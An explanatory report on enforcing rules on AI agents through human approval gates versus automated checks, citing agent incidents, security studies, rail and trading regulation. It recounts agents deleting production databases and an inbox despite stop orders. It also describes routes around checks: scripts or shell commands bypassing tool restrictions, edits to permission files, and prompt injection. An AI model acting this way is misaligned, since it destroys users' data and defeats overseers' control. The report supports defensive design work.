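# Human approval and built-in checks as ways to enforce rules on autonomous systems

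## What counts as enforcing a rule on an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a series of actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless trains, trading programs, aircraft autopilots and, more recently, AI agents, which use a language model to choose their own actions. The people responsible for such a system usually set rules on what it may do, and they can enforce those rules in two broad ways. They can require a person to approve an action or give a person the means to stop it, or they can build into the software or machinery a check that the action must pass. Engineers and regulators disagree about which to rely on and how to combine them. Some people also think certain decisions should stay with a person, however well a check performs.

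To compare these positions, it helps to know what each arrangement does when a system is about to take a forbidden action. Some arrangements that look like enforcement do nothing at that point.

### How an agent acts

An AI agent receives a task in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. Its language model only produces text, so to affect anything outside, it makes a tool call, which is a request for other software to run a command, send an email or delete a file. The model reads the result, which comes back as text, and chooses the next call, repeating this until the task ends.

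Before the model's request takes effect, it passes through the program that runs the model and reads its requests, perhaps an intermediary, and the server that holds the files. This chain of software is the action's execution path. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses the phrase more broadly, to mean everything an agent does on a task. An execution path in this broader sense may have a handful of steps or thousands, and the same agent may take a different path the next time it does the same task, so nobody can verify all of its behaviour in advance.

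Suppose an engineer asks an agent to "clean up old files" on a company's servers. The agent finds a large database with an old-looking name and proposes a tool call to delete it. This is the production database, the live copy that the company's customers depend on. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) uses the word "overreach" for actions like this one, which go beyond what the user requested.

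Accidents similar to the one in the example have happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed a live system, including a database with years of course data, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which parts were real and which were duplicates. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, traced the loss to a command the agent ran in Terraform, a program that builds and tears down cloud infrastructure.

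### One rule, five arrangements

Suppose the company's rule is "no deletion of production data without authority". The easiest way to apply it is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts. The model will propose such deletions less often, but if it still proposes one, the request goes to the database server, which carries it out. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that prompting makes a violation less likely but cannot enforce the rule, because nothing prevents the action once the agent has chosen it.

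The engineer could instead watch the agent's log, ready to stop it. This is human intervention, in which the system carries on unless a person halts it. Only a stop command that arrives in time can save the database, so the engineer has to be watching, understand what she sees, and act faster than the agent. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a claim by the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, that a coding agent deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call. There was probably no chance to interrupt it partway through.

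With a human gate, approval comes before the action. The software that receives the tool call holds it, shows it to the engineer, and forwards it only if she approves. If she is away, the database is safe because the server that would delete it has not yet received the request. A human gate can therefore be as much a part of the execution path as any automatic test, since the engineer decides and the software enforces her decision. Kaptein and colleagues similarly describe human approval as a step that a governance mechanism can invoke, and they see the real design work as deciding when to ask and what to show the reviewer.

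Software can also enforce a rule through a built-in check, a test in the execution path that blocks any action that fails it, with no person needed at that moment. In its simplest form, the check looks up the target in a list of production databases and, if it finds a match, blocks the deletion unless the owner has authorised it. Such a check is deterministic, so the same action in the same system state always gets the same result. The block may be hard, meaning the engineer cannot dismiss it, or soft, meaning she gets a warning that she can click away.

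Access control is the crudest kind of deterministic rule. For example, if an agent's account has no permission to delete databases, the server rejects any attempt to do so. Kaptein and colleagues count this as genuine enforcement, with the drawback that it usually ignores what the agent did earlier. They propose rules with four inputs: which agent is acting, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes next, and the state of the organisation around it. Such a rule could allow the deletion only if the agent had made and verified a backup earlier in the run.

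A deterministic rule is predictable, but it can still be wrong. If the company's list labeled the production database as a test copy, the rule would allow the deletion every time. The incident with Grigorev's laptop suggests that such a mix-up is plausible.

A classifier check puts a second AI model in the same position. The model reads the proposed call, perhaps together with the engineer's request, and judges whether deleting this database is part of cleaning up old files. Only the verdict comes from the model, and ordinary code still does the blocking. The company doesn't have to list its production databases beforehand, but it accepts some inconsistency because, as Yan notes, the same tool description may receive different labels on different runs. Yan's own classifier receives a tool's name, description and input format, but not the details of the particular call, so its label for a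 tool that deletes databases would not depend on whether the agent aimed the tool at a scratch copy or the live system.

A gate, a deterministic rule and a classifier check work only if the deletion has to pass through them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Yan places a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agent and the service, where it can hold or refuse each call before it takes effect. Checks inside the agent's own program are weaker because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, an agent able to write code could in principle write code that bypasses them. For example, an agent could avoid a check on the "delete database" tool by writing a script that deletes the same data by another route.

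### The deleted inbox

An accident in February 2026 shows how an instruction and a person watching can fail at the same time. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research, was using OpenClaw on her email. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), acts without waiting for a prompt.

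Yue described the incident in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. She had asked the agent to look at her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages in bulk. Her screenshot shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with its own comment, "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

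Yue attributed this to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software condenses the earlier part. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in the process, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

Nothing else enforced the instruction, so the protection was lost when the text disappeared. The cause may well have been a bug in memory handling, and an agent that kept the instruction might have obeyed it. The test inbox is some evidence for this. Yan likewise concludes that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and adds that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late. This was a single accident reported by its victim, so it cannot show how often instructions fail.

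According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw's code contains a fixed response to a plain "stop". She had not sent a plain "stop", so her messages probably reached the model as more conversation, which it could follow or ignore. The release notes for version 2026.2.24, whose number corresponds to the day after Willison's post, add "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and an exact "do not do that" to the recognised stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). Two of Yue's three orders now match, though the notes do not mention her. The third, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the listed phrases, and the match has to cover the whole message.

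OpenClaw also has a human approval step that could have held the deletions. According to *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw's documentation of the feature from later in 2026, a command runs on the user's machine only if the general policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, where the settings require it, the user approves. When the approval setting is "always", every command waits for a person's approval. If the agent alters a command after requesting approval, the software rejects it as a mismatch. The February release notes include fixes to this feature, so some version of it existed at the time. Yue's screenshot shows the agent working through terminal commands, the kind of action the feature covers. She called the episode a rookie mistake, but her posts don't show whether she had the feature switched on.

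### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

OpenClaw's gate has a setting for when the software needs an approval but cannot reach anyone to ask, perhaps because the approval app is not running. The owner chooses in advance whether the software then blocks the command ("deny", the default) or lets it run ("full"). A person is supposed to decide under either setting, but only "deny" protects the production database overnight if nobody can be reached.

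Enforcement arrangements differ in whether a person or a machine decides, and separately in what happens if no decision comes because the person is asleep or the checking software has crashed. An arrangement fails closed if it refuses the action in that case, as when the engineer never answers and the deletion never runs. It fails open if the action goes ahead, as when the classifier times out and the software forwards the deletion anyway. Human and machine checks can each fail open or closed, which gives four combinations.

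| | No decision: the deletion goes ahead | No decision: the software refuses the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides** | The engineer watches the log and can press stop, or a gate lets the call through when she does not answer | A gate holds the call until she approves it |
| **A machine decides** | A classifier check whose software forwards the call when the classifier does not respond | A deterministic rule whose software refuses when it cannot tell whether the database is in production |

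A person who only watches belongs in the top left, because her silence counts as permission. She moves to the top right only if the software waits for her approval. In the bottom row, the choice often depends on a detail of the code. For example, the February release notes describe a change to how OpenClaw handles commands nested inside other commands. If there are more layers than it can unwrap, it now fails closed. Before that change, a command nested deeply enough could bypass the approval step.

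Much of the discussion about keeping a human in the loop assumes that a person's involvement settles both who approves an action and what happens when no approval comes. At three in the morning, an automatic rule that fails closed, blocking deletions it can't check, protects a database better than a human gate that fails open, allowing deletions when nobody answers. But failing closed also delays legitimate actions until somebody wakes up. The delay hardly matters when the action is deleting old files, but it does harm when the action is restarting a server that customers need.

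A system can also escalate by sending the action to a person when the machine has no usable answer. Yan's proxy does this whenever the classifier fails, returns something invalid or reports low confidence. In one OpenClaw mode, a command on the permitted list runs at once, while any other command goes to an AI reviewer, and the software can then pass it on to a person. Escalation only postpones the second question, since the person may be unreachable too, and OpenClaw's chain ends with the same choice between "deny" and "full".

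### Wrong answers from a working check

A check that runs without interruption can still make errors. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, such as deleting a production database misclassified as an old backup. Its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops, such as deleting an old backup misclassified as production data. Both rates also apply to human approvers. Yan observes that the two errors differ in severity: a dangerous tool labeled harmless may escape the rule meant for it, while a harmless tool labeled dangerous usually causes an unnecessary prompt or block.

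Neither the miss rate nor the false-block rate means much alone. OpenClaw's "deny" mode, which blocks every command on the user's machine, has a miss rate of zero for those commands and a false-block rate of 100 per cent. The "full" mode, which runs everything without asking, has a miss rate of 100 per cent and a false-block rate of zero.

The proportion of dangerous actions also matters. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a check has a miss rate of 20 per cent and a false-block rate of 10 per cent. The check stops 8 dangerous deletions and misses 2, and it also stops 99 of the 990 harmless ones. If the software escalates everything the check stops, the engineer receives 107 requests and should approve 99 of them. These are the conditions for approval fatigue, in which a person pays less attention because they have to approve many mostly harmless actions.

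## The case for a person who approves each consequential action

When the engineer asks her agent to clean up old files, a classifier can read her request and a deterministic rule can look up a database in a list, but only she knows whether she wanted that database deleted. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) base their case for human approval on this limit in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They argue that the central problem in securing agents is judging whether an action matches what the user wants, and that no model can solve it without the user. They claim that involving a person makes the decision more accurate, which differs from the view that people should make some decisions however well a machine would make them.

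Proponents of human approval want a person to approve only consequential actions. Under their proposals, software would let an agent read a file in its own project without asking, but would require approval before the agent ran a command that modifies system files.

### What only the user knows

A model that checks an agent's actions usually compares them with the user's request, so a vague request gives it little basis for judging them. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change. "Read the file and follow its instructions" lets whoever wrote the file, possibly an attacker, direct the agent with the user's authority. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for planting instructions where an agent will read them.

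More careful prompts would help, but Wang and colleagues argue that some ambiguities remain however good the model is, because the text lacks the information needed to resolve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Another user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent targeted the branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

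Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues on programming tasks with missing details, in which letting the agent ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74 per cent. The experiment measured whether tasks were finished, not whether accidents were prevented, and the agents received answers to questions rather than approval of commands. Still, the agents needed information that they could not work out alone.

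If software asks for approval because it lacks information, it matters whom it asks. A colleague on night duty may be no more accurate than a classifier about what the engineer meant. The engineer knows what she wants but may not know the state of the servers. In the accident that began with Grigorev's new laptop, the automation treated real systems as duplicates, and a user who trusted its description could have approved the deletion in good faith.

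Wang and colleagues also argue that if a web page tricks an agent into sending out a password file, a second model that reads the same page may be tricked too. They consider this problem structural and think better models would not remove it. Anthropic's design for Claude Code's auto mode suggests that the problem depends on what the second model reads. In this mode, a classifier check replaces the user's approval. Before the classifier sees the session, the software removes web pages, file contents and other tool results, along with the agent's own explanations. An instruction hidden in a web page can still mislead the agent, but it can't reach the classifier directly. The drawback is that the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a real query or made it up.

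Anthropic's experience gives more support to the argument about ambiguity. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's history. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions but has not found a fix that does more good than harm.

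However, a classifier doesn't have to resolve an ambiguity to handle it safely. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the classifier follows that instruction, it blocks the deletion of the similarly named job, and the agent must find another way or ask. The argument from ambiguity is therefore a reason to consult the user in unclear cases, but not to require her approval for consequential actions she plainly requested.

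Wang and colleagues also argue that intent is more reliable when people state it than when a model infers it. In their example, software can instantly check a rule that permits reading only inside the project folder, whereas a model would have to decide whether reading a system's account file is relevant to fixing a web app. The rule is more predictable, but it is a built-in check, so the example supports letting users set limits more than it supports having a person approve each action.

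The evidence is mixed even for setting limits. Yan had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of agent actions. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them when the action came up.

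### What companies deploy

Wang and colleagues' last argument is that industry has already chosen human controls. They reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 deployed agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, relying on public documentation and company blogs for the deployed systems. The table gives their counts for papers and systems and shows who or what decides at the moment the agent acts.

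| Mechanism | Who or what decides when the agent acts | Papers | Deployed systems, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings, which limit the files, tools or networks the agent can reach | Software | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | A person | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | Software, or the agent itself | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data and tools | Software | 8 | 0 |
| Intent inferred from the user's request | Usually a model | 5 | 0 |

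They treat this as a natural experiment in which companies working independently all kept people involved, and none trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But only runtime approval makes an action wait for a person's decision. Scope settings are built-in checks that people configure, and some of the written policies are weaker still. Wang and colleagues classify 5 of 14 deployed policy layers as prompt text that the agent is supposed to obey, which Kaptein and colleagues do not count as enforcement.

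The claim about trusting a model alone was already doubtful in April. Wang and colleagues' own appendix lists one deployed system, CrewAI, that uses a model as a judge. According to the newsletter item *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, auto mode was released on 24 March 2026, before the survey's cut-off, although it was then only a research preview. Anthropic describes auto mode's classifier as "a substitute for a human approver".

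Other companies followed. In late April, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, announced a similar feature for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can access. When an action would cross those limits, a separate reviewing agent can now decide in the user's place whether to allow it. The limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Cursor, another coding tool, runs any call on its list of permitted calls, tries to run others in a sandbox, and sends the rest to a classifier with the user's current request, as Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* explains. By 23 June this was Cursor's default, and Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that its documentation called the list and classifier best-effort guardrails rather than hard security boundaries.

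Human approval was still common in early summer. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in late May and early June and found that four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. The exception, ChatGPT's agent mode, gave them no way to set permission rules for its remote browser. From 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

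None of these products leaves everything to a model. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For an individual action, however, Wang and colleagues' claim no longer holds, because a command that the classifier allows runs without human review. These classifiers also compare actions with the user's request, which is close to the category the survey found in no deployed system.

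Counting the companies' earlier choices as evidence for human approval would mean counting their later ones against it. Neither seems to deserve much weight, since companies care about speed and annoyance as well as accuracy. Anthropic's stated reasons for its change include fewer interruptions and tests in which the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did.

### How a sound gate works

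The value of a person's approval depends on the procedure around it. Suppose an agent tries to delete a database called analytics_old, and the company requires a person to approve deletions.

The agent first submits a proposal that names the operation and the target. Its account has no permission to delete databases, so it can only propose a deletion. With that permission, the agent could bypass the approval gate by using another tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 77 of them, restrictions on the agent's built-in tools did not cover the commands it could type into the operating system. For example, an agent that could not open a file with its reading tool could display it with a typed command.

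Next, the software halts execution, so nothing reaches the database server while the request waits. If it only notified the engineer as the deletion went ahead, she might be too late to save the data. In 40 per cent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the harm, some or all of the loss was permanent.

The engineer then needs to see the target, its current state, the exact change and the reason for it. The target must include the server and account, because there may be an analytics_old in both the test and production systems. The current state might show that a customer's order reached the database two minutes ago. Without it, she, like the agent, can judge only by the name. From the exact change, she can see whether the command would also delete the backups, as it did at PocketOS. The reason lets her compare the action with her request. Of the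 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 67.3 per cent said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task.

The software itself should collect the target, state and change, and present the reason as the agent's claim. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier because they could lead it to a bad decision, for instance if the agent claimed that the user had implicitly approved the action. The same claim could presumably mislead a tired engineer.

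When a person approves an action, the software should tie the approval to that exact action and refuse any other, as OpenClaw does. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one deletion and carry out another. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something they didn't expect, though a misleading approval prompt could also explain that.

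Many products deliberately let one approval cover more than one action. Wang and colleagues found that the most common way to reduce prompts is an "always allow" button, which also approves future actions of the same kind, so each click widens what the agent can do without asking. The situation can also change before an approved action runs. If a colleague puts analytics_old back into service while the request is waiting, an approval tied only to the command would still allow the deletion. The software should therefore confirm, just before execution, that the state the engineer saw still holds.

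A separate process then carries out the deletion, using credentials that the agent never holds. If the agent ran the approved command itself, it would need permission to delete databases, and the gate would work only as long as the agent waited for approval. Zhong and colleagues apply this separation in YoloFS, an experimental file system in which the agent cannot make its own changes permanent.

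If nobody answers an approval request, it should expire and count as a refusal. If it stayed open, the engineer might approve it the next morning using information that was hours old. After a refusal, the agent has to submit a new proposal with current information.

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Many gates in use don't give the reviewer enough information. According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's Actions feature and the agent Manus by default request approval with almost no context. Claude Code's prompts show the text of the command, which a programmer can often judge but most other people can't. Some products show a file before and after an edit, or a plan of the work, but most prompts concern single commands and show only a line of text.

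Even a programmer may be unable to tell from that line what will happen. Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from pages on the code-hosting site GitHub where users report software problems. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack the system, and 83 described a flaw without demonstrated harm. Inadequate review of the agent's actions by the user was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative (a few reports fell into both groups).

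One of the uninformative prompts was for permission to run "python3 setup.py". This command runs whatever code setup.py contains, though it looks like a routine installation step. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a chain of commands with error checks and a search. The chain was harmless, but the user had to decode it to know that. Zhong and colleagues also describe a build command that triggers a malicious component, which reads the user's login key for other machines. The prompt would show only the build command, so reading it carefully would not reveal the theft.

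The 31 reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people report failures and rarely mention approvals that went well. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers reviewed its output. The larger number, 80, suggests that some users had given up on approval. Zhong and colleagues link the two numbers, arguing that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything.

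Anthropic's usage figures suggest that people give a considered answer when they can understand the question. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the first figure doesn't measure how much danger they catch.

Zhong and colleagues propose showing users the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent run commands but holds the resulting changes in a staging area, where the user can review which files were added, altered or deleted before making anything permanent. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the changes stayed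 in the staging area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as in the ordinary set-up, with fewer interruptions.

A user could still overlook a harmful change in the list. Staging also works only for files the system controls. It cannot hold back an email or the deletion of a database on a remote server, so the person has to see the likely effect of those actions and decide beforehand.

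## The case for checks that run before every action without a person

Human approval protects a production database only if someone reads and understands each request. A built-in check runs the same test at any hour and can keep up with an agent that wipes a database in a single call. But the company has to define the test in advance or trust an AI model to judge each action.

### What a check needs before it can enforce a rule

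Security engineers worked out most of the requirements long before AI agents existed. In 1972, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and a panel of specialists studied how to keep malicious users away from data they had no right to see. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), recommends a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

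The panel had in mind a user who held a legitimate account and could write and run his own programs. An AI agent is in much the same position, although it may do damage by mistake. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism: it must always run, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

A check that always runs must cover every route an agent could take to the same result. It must catch a database deletion whether the agent calls a database tool, types a command or writes a script. Many of the restrictions in Zhong and colleagues' reports did not cover typed commands. The safest place for the check is on the database server or directly in front of it, because every route passes through there.

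For the check to be tamper-proof, the agent must also be unable to change it, its settings, or any list it uses. A coding agent that runs under an engineer's own account may be able to edit any file she can, including the one that holds the agent's permissions. Anthropic's classifier has a rule against such edits. Running the agent under a separate account that has no right to change those files would protect them better.

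The size requirement is the hardest to meet. Anderson's example is a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The operating system suspended that check whenever it handled input and output for the user. The operating system itself didn't qualify as a reference monitor because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze completely. Several teams had also already broken into it.

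A rule that refuses any deletion unless the target is on a list takes a few lines of code, and an engineer can test every branch. Engineers can't test a language model this thoroughly, because nobody can read its parameters and establish how it will answer in every case. So even if a classifier check is unavoidable and tamper-proof, its owner can only estimate how reliable it is. Hiring people to attack it doesn't establish its reliability either, because, as Anderson points out, a system's security is still unknown after such a team fails to break in.

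*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. The simplest check on the production database does the opposite. It allows an action unless the target is on a list of production systems. If a colleague sets up a new production database and forgets to list it, the agent can delete it, and nobody is likely to notice the gap beforehand. If the agent may instead delete only databases on a list of disposable ones, a forgotten entry causes a refusal, and somebody soon notices because the agent can't finish its work.

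Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism about any design that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority it confirmed may have changed. An "always allow" button is one such design.

Some recent agent software follows the same pattern. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a program in which the model only proposes actions and the host application decides which to carry out. They claim no formal guarantee of safety, so their software has the reference monitor's structure but not the proof that Anderson wanted.

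Refusing by default is practical when few actions are permitted. A company can list its disposable databases more easily than it can list every command a coding agent might legitimately need, and a short list of commands would block much harmless work.

### Two industries that stopped relying on attention

American regulators have twice decided that a person's attention was not enough to enforce a safety rule on a fast or heavy machine. In the first case, a commuter train passed a red signal near Chatsworth, California, on 12 September 2008 and collided head-on with a freight train, killing 25 people. The NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12*, a summary by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, attributes the collision to the commuter train's driver, who missed the signal because he was texting. The rules also forbade him to use his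 phone, but that rule and the rule about signals both depended on him to obey them.

The NTSB also named the lack of a built-in check, positive train control, as a contributing factor. This system uses equipment on the train and beside the track to follow the train's movement, and it applies the brakes if the driver fails to. Later in 2008, Congress required it on main lines with regular passenger services and on the largest railroads' busy main lines that carry certain hazardous materials.

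Installing positive train control took twelve years. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the original deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress extended it that year. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background* on the extension gives the new deadline as the end of 2018, or the end of 2020 for some railroads. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it. The government had contributed about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

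*The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*, from the Belfer Center, reports that by January 2021 the accident board had investigated 154 accidents, with 305 deaths, that it considered preventable by positive train control. The board's judgment about past accidents is weaker evidence than a measured fall in accidents after installation. But its judgment about Chatsworth is hard to fault, because the signal was red and the system would have stopped the train before it reached the signal.

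The check also has a narrow job, which is to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, entry into work zones and movement through a wrongly set switch. The head of the Federal Railroad Administration said that it does not replace the people who operate trains. The software intervenes only when the train is about to break one of a few rules that engineers can state in terms of position and speed.

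The second case comes from stock trading. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the exchange. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011, although the SEC postponed some requirements until that November.

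Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, suffered the kind of accident the rule was meant to prevent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to a technician who failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers in the firm's order router, the system that sends orders to the markets. That server still held an old function, and on 1 August 2012 a new type of order activated it. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left the function unable to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest it. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

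Staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also wasn't connected to order entry, so even an employee who recognised the problem at once would have needed another way to stop the router.

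The SEC described automatic controls that Knight lacked. One would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another would have blocked new orders once the whole firm exceeded a set amount of capital. Either could probably have limited the losses. Knight's checks against erroneous orders came before the router, but the fault was inside it. A company makes the same mistake with an agent if it checks the agent's plan but not the commands that follow.

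Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The case is strong evidence against relying on people to watch a fast system. It is less clear evidence for automatic checks, because the first thing to fail was an automatic check, the share counter. For a year before the failure, the rule had also required Knight to have working controls, but nothing in the market blocked a broker that didn't have them.

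### Deterministic rules in an airline test

A red signal and a capital limit are easy to express in software. The policies companies give AI agents are longer, and researchers have only recently measured what happens when code enforces parts of them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses a public test in which an agent handles customer service for a simulated airline. The agent receives the airline's policy as text and has tools for changing bookings. The tools check only that a request is well-formed, so the agent can cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it. In 78 per cent of the failures observed, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

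Reddy and colleagues put four small programs in front of the tools. They call these programs gates, but no person is involved, and in this report they count as deterministic rules. Each rule receives the name of the tool, the details of the call and the current contents of the database, and allows or rejects the call. The most important rule blocks a cancellation if the fare, the timing, the insurance or a flight already taken makes the booking ineligible. The others block incorrect baggage changes, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent has not read first.

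When a rule rejects a tool call, the tool never runs. The agent gets the reason instead of the tool's usual result and can then try something else, such as explaining to the customer why a refund is impossible. In one task, the simulated customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the rules, and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The rule checks the booking record, so the customer's false information doesn't affect it. A human approver would have to check the same record to do as well.

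The main experiment used gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task correctly, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of tasks it completed in all five runs.

| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 29.6 | 42.0 |
| The same tasks again, 15 new runs each | 30.8 | 43.1 |
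| The 26 tasks in which a rule blocked something | 13.8 | 33.1 |
| The 24 tasks in which no rule did | 46.7 | 51.7 |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 8.0 | 26.0 |

The gain held up when Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment, and most of it came from tasks in which a rule had blocked a call. The small gain on the remaining tasks could be due to chance. The rules helped the agent finish its work because the forbidden change was often what ruined the task, and the agent could not have known it had made a mistake.

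Some of the four rules were much more useful than others. Reddy and colleagues checked how often each was right by comparing its rejections with a correct solution of the task. All 161 of the cancellation rule's rejections were justified. The baggage rule was perfectly consistent, but 40 of its 42 rejections blocked a call that the correct solution contains.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation rule accounted for almost all of the improvement, but their evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. They tested a set of five candidate rules, removing one at a time. Only removing the cancellation rule lowered the success rate, and the drop was just 2 points, against a total gain of about 12. Removing the passenger rule, which never made a wrong rejection, raised the rate by 4 points. Differences this small may well be noise, so the counts of right and wrong rejections are a better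 guide to which rules deserve trust.

The test is also limited as evidence about accidents because it measures completed tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules using the same policy and tasks that they then used for testing, and they did not try the simpler alternative of stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt. Part of the gain may come from the explanation given with a rejection rather than from the block itself. Blocking sometimes did not help, as in one task where the agent kept running into the same rule and never found a permitted way to finish. In a simulated shop whose tools already refuse forbidden changes, extra rules brought no improvement, and a programming error in one of them blocked corrected requests.

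The rules may also help more capable models. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, although Reddy and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because they did not repeat the test. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a related design on several models, including newer ones. Code checks what the tool records can establish, and a separate model answers fixed questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. The share of airline tasks completed in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for two. The check rarely intervened with some models. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, it sent back an average of 0.08 proposals per run, or about one every twelve runs.

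That design also shows how a check can improve an agent's average performance without enforcing anything. After the check sends back two proposed changes, the software carries out the next one unchecked so that the agent never gets stuck. A forbidden cancellation therefore goes through the third time the agent proposes it. Reddy and colleagues' rules can reject the same call indefinitely, although their software lets a call through if a rule crashes.

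### How a classifier check decides

An airline agent has a few tools that change bookings, but a coding agent can type any command, and whether a command is acceptable often depends on what its user wanted. Claude Code's auto mode handles this by combining fixed rules with a classifier check.

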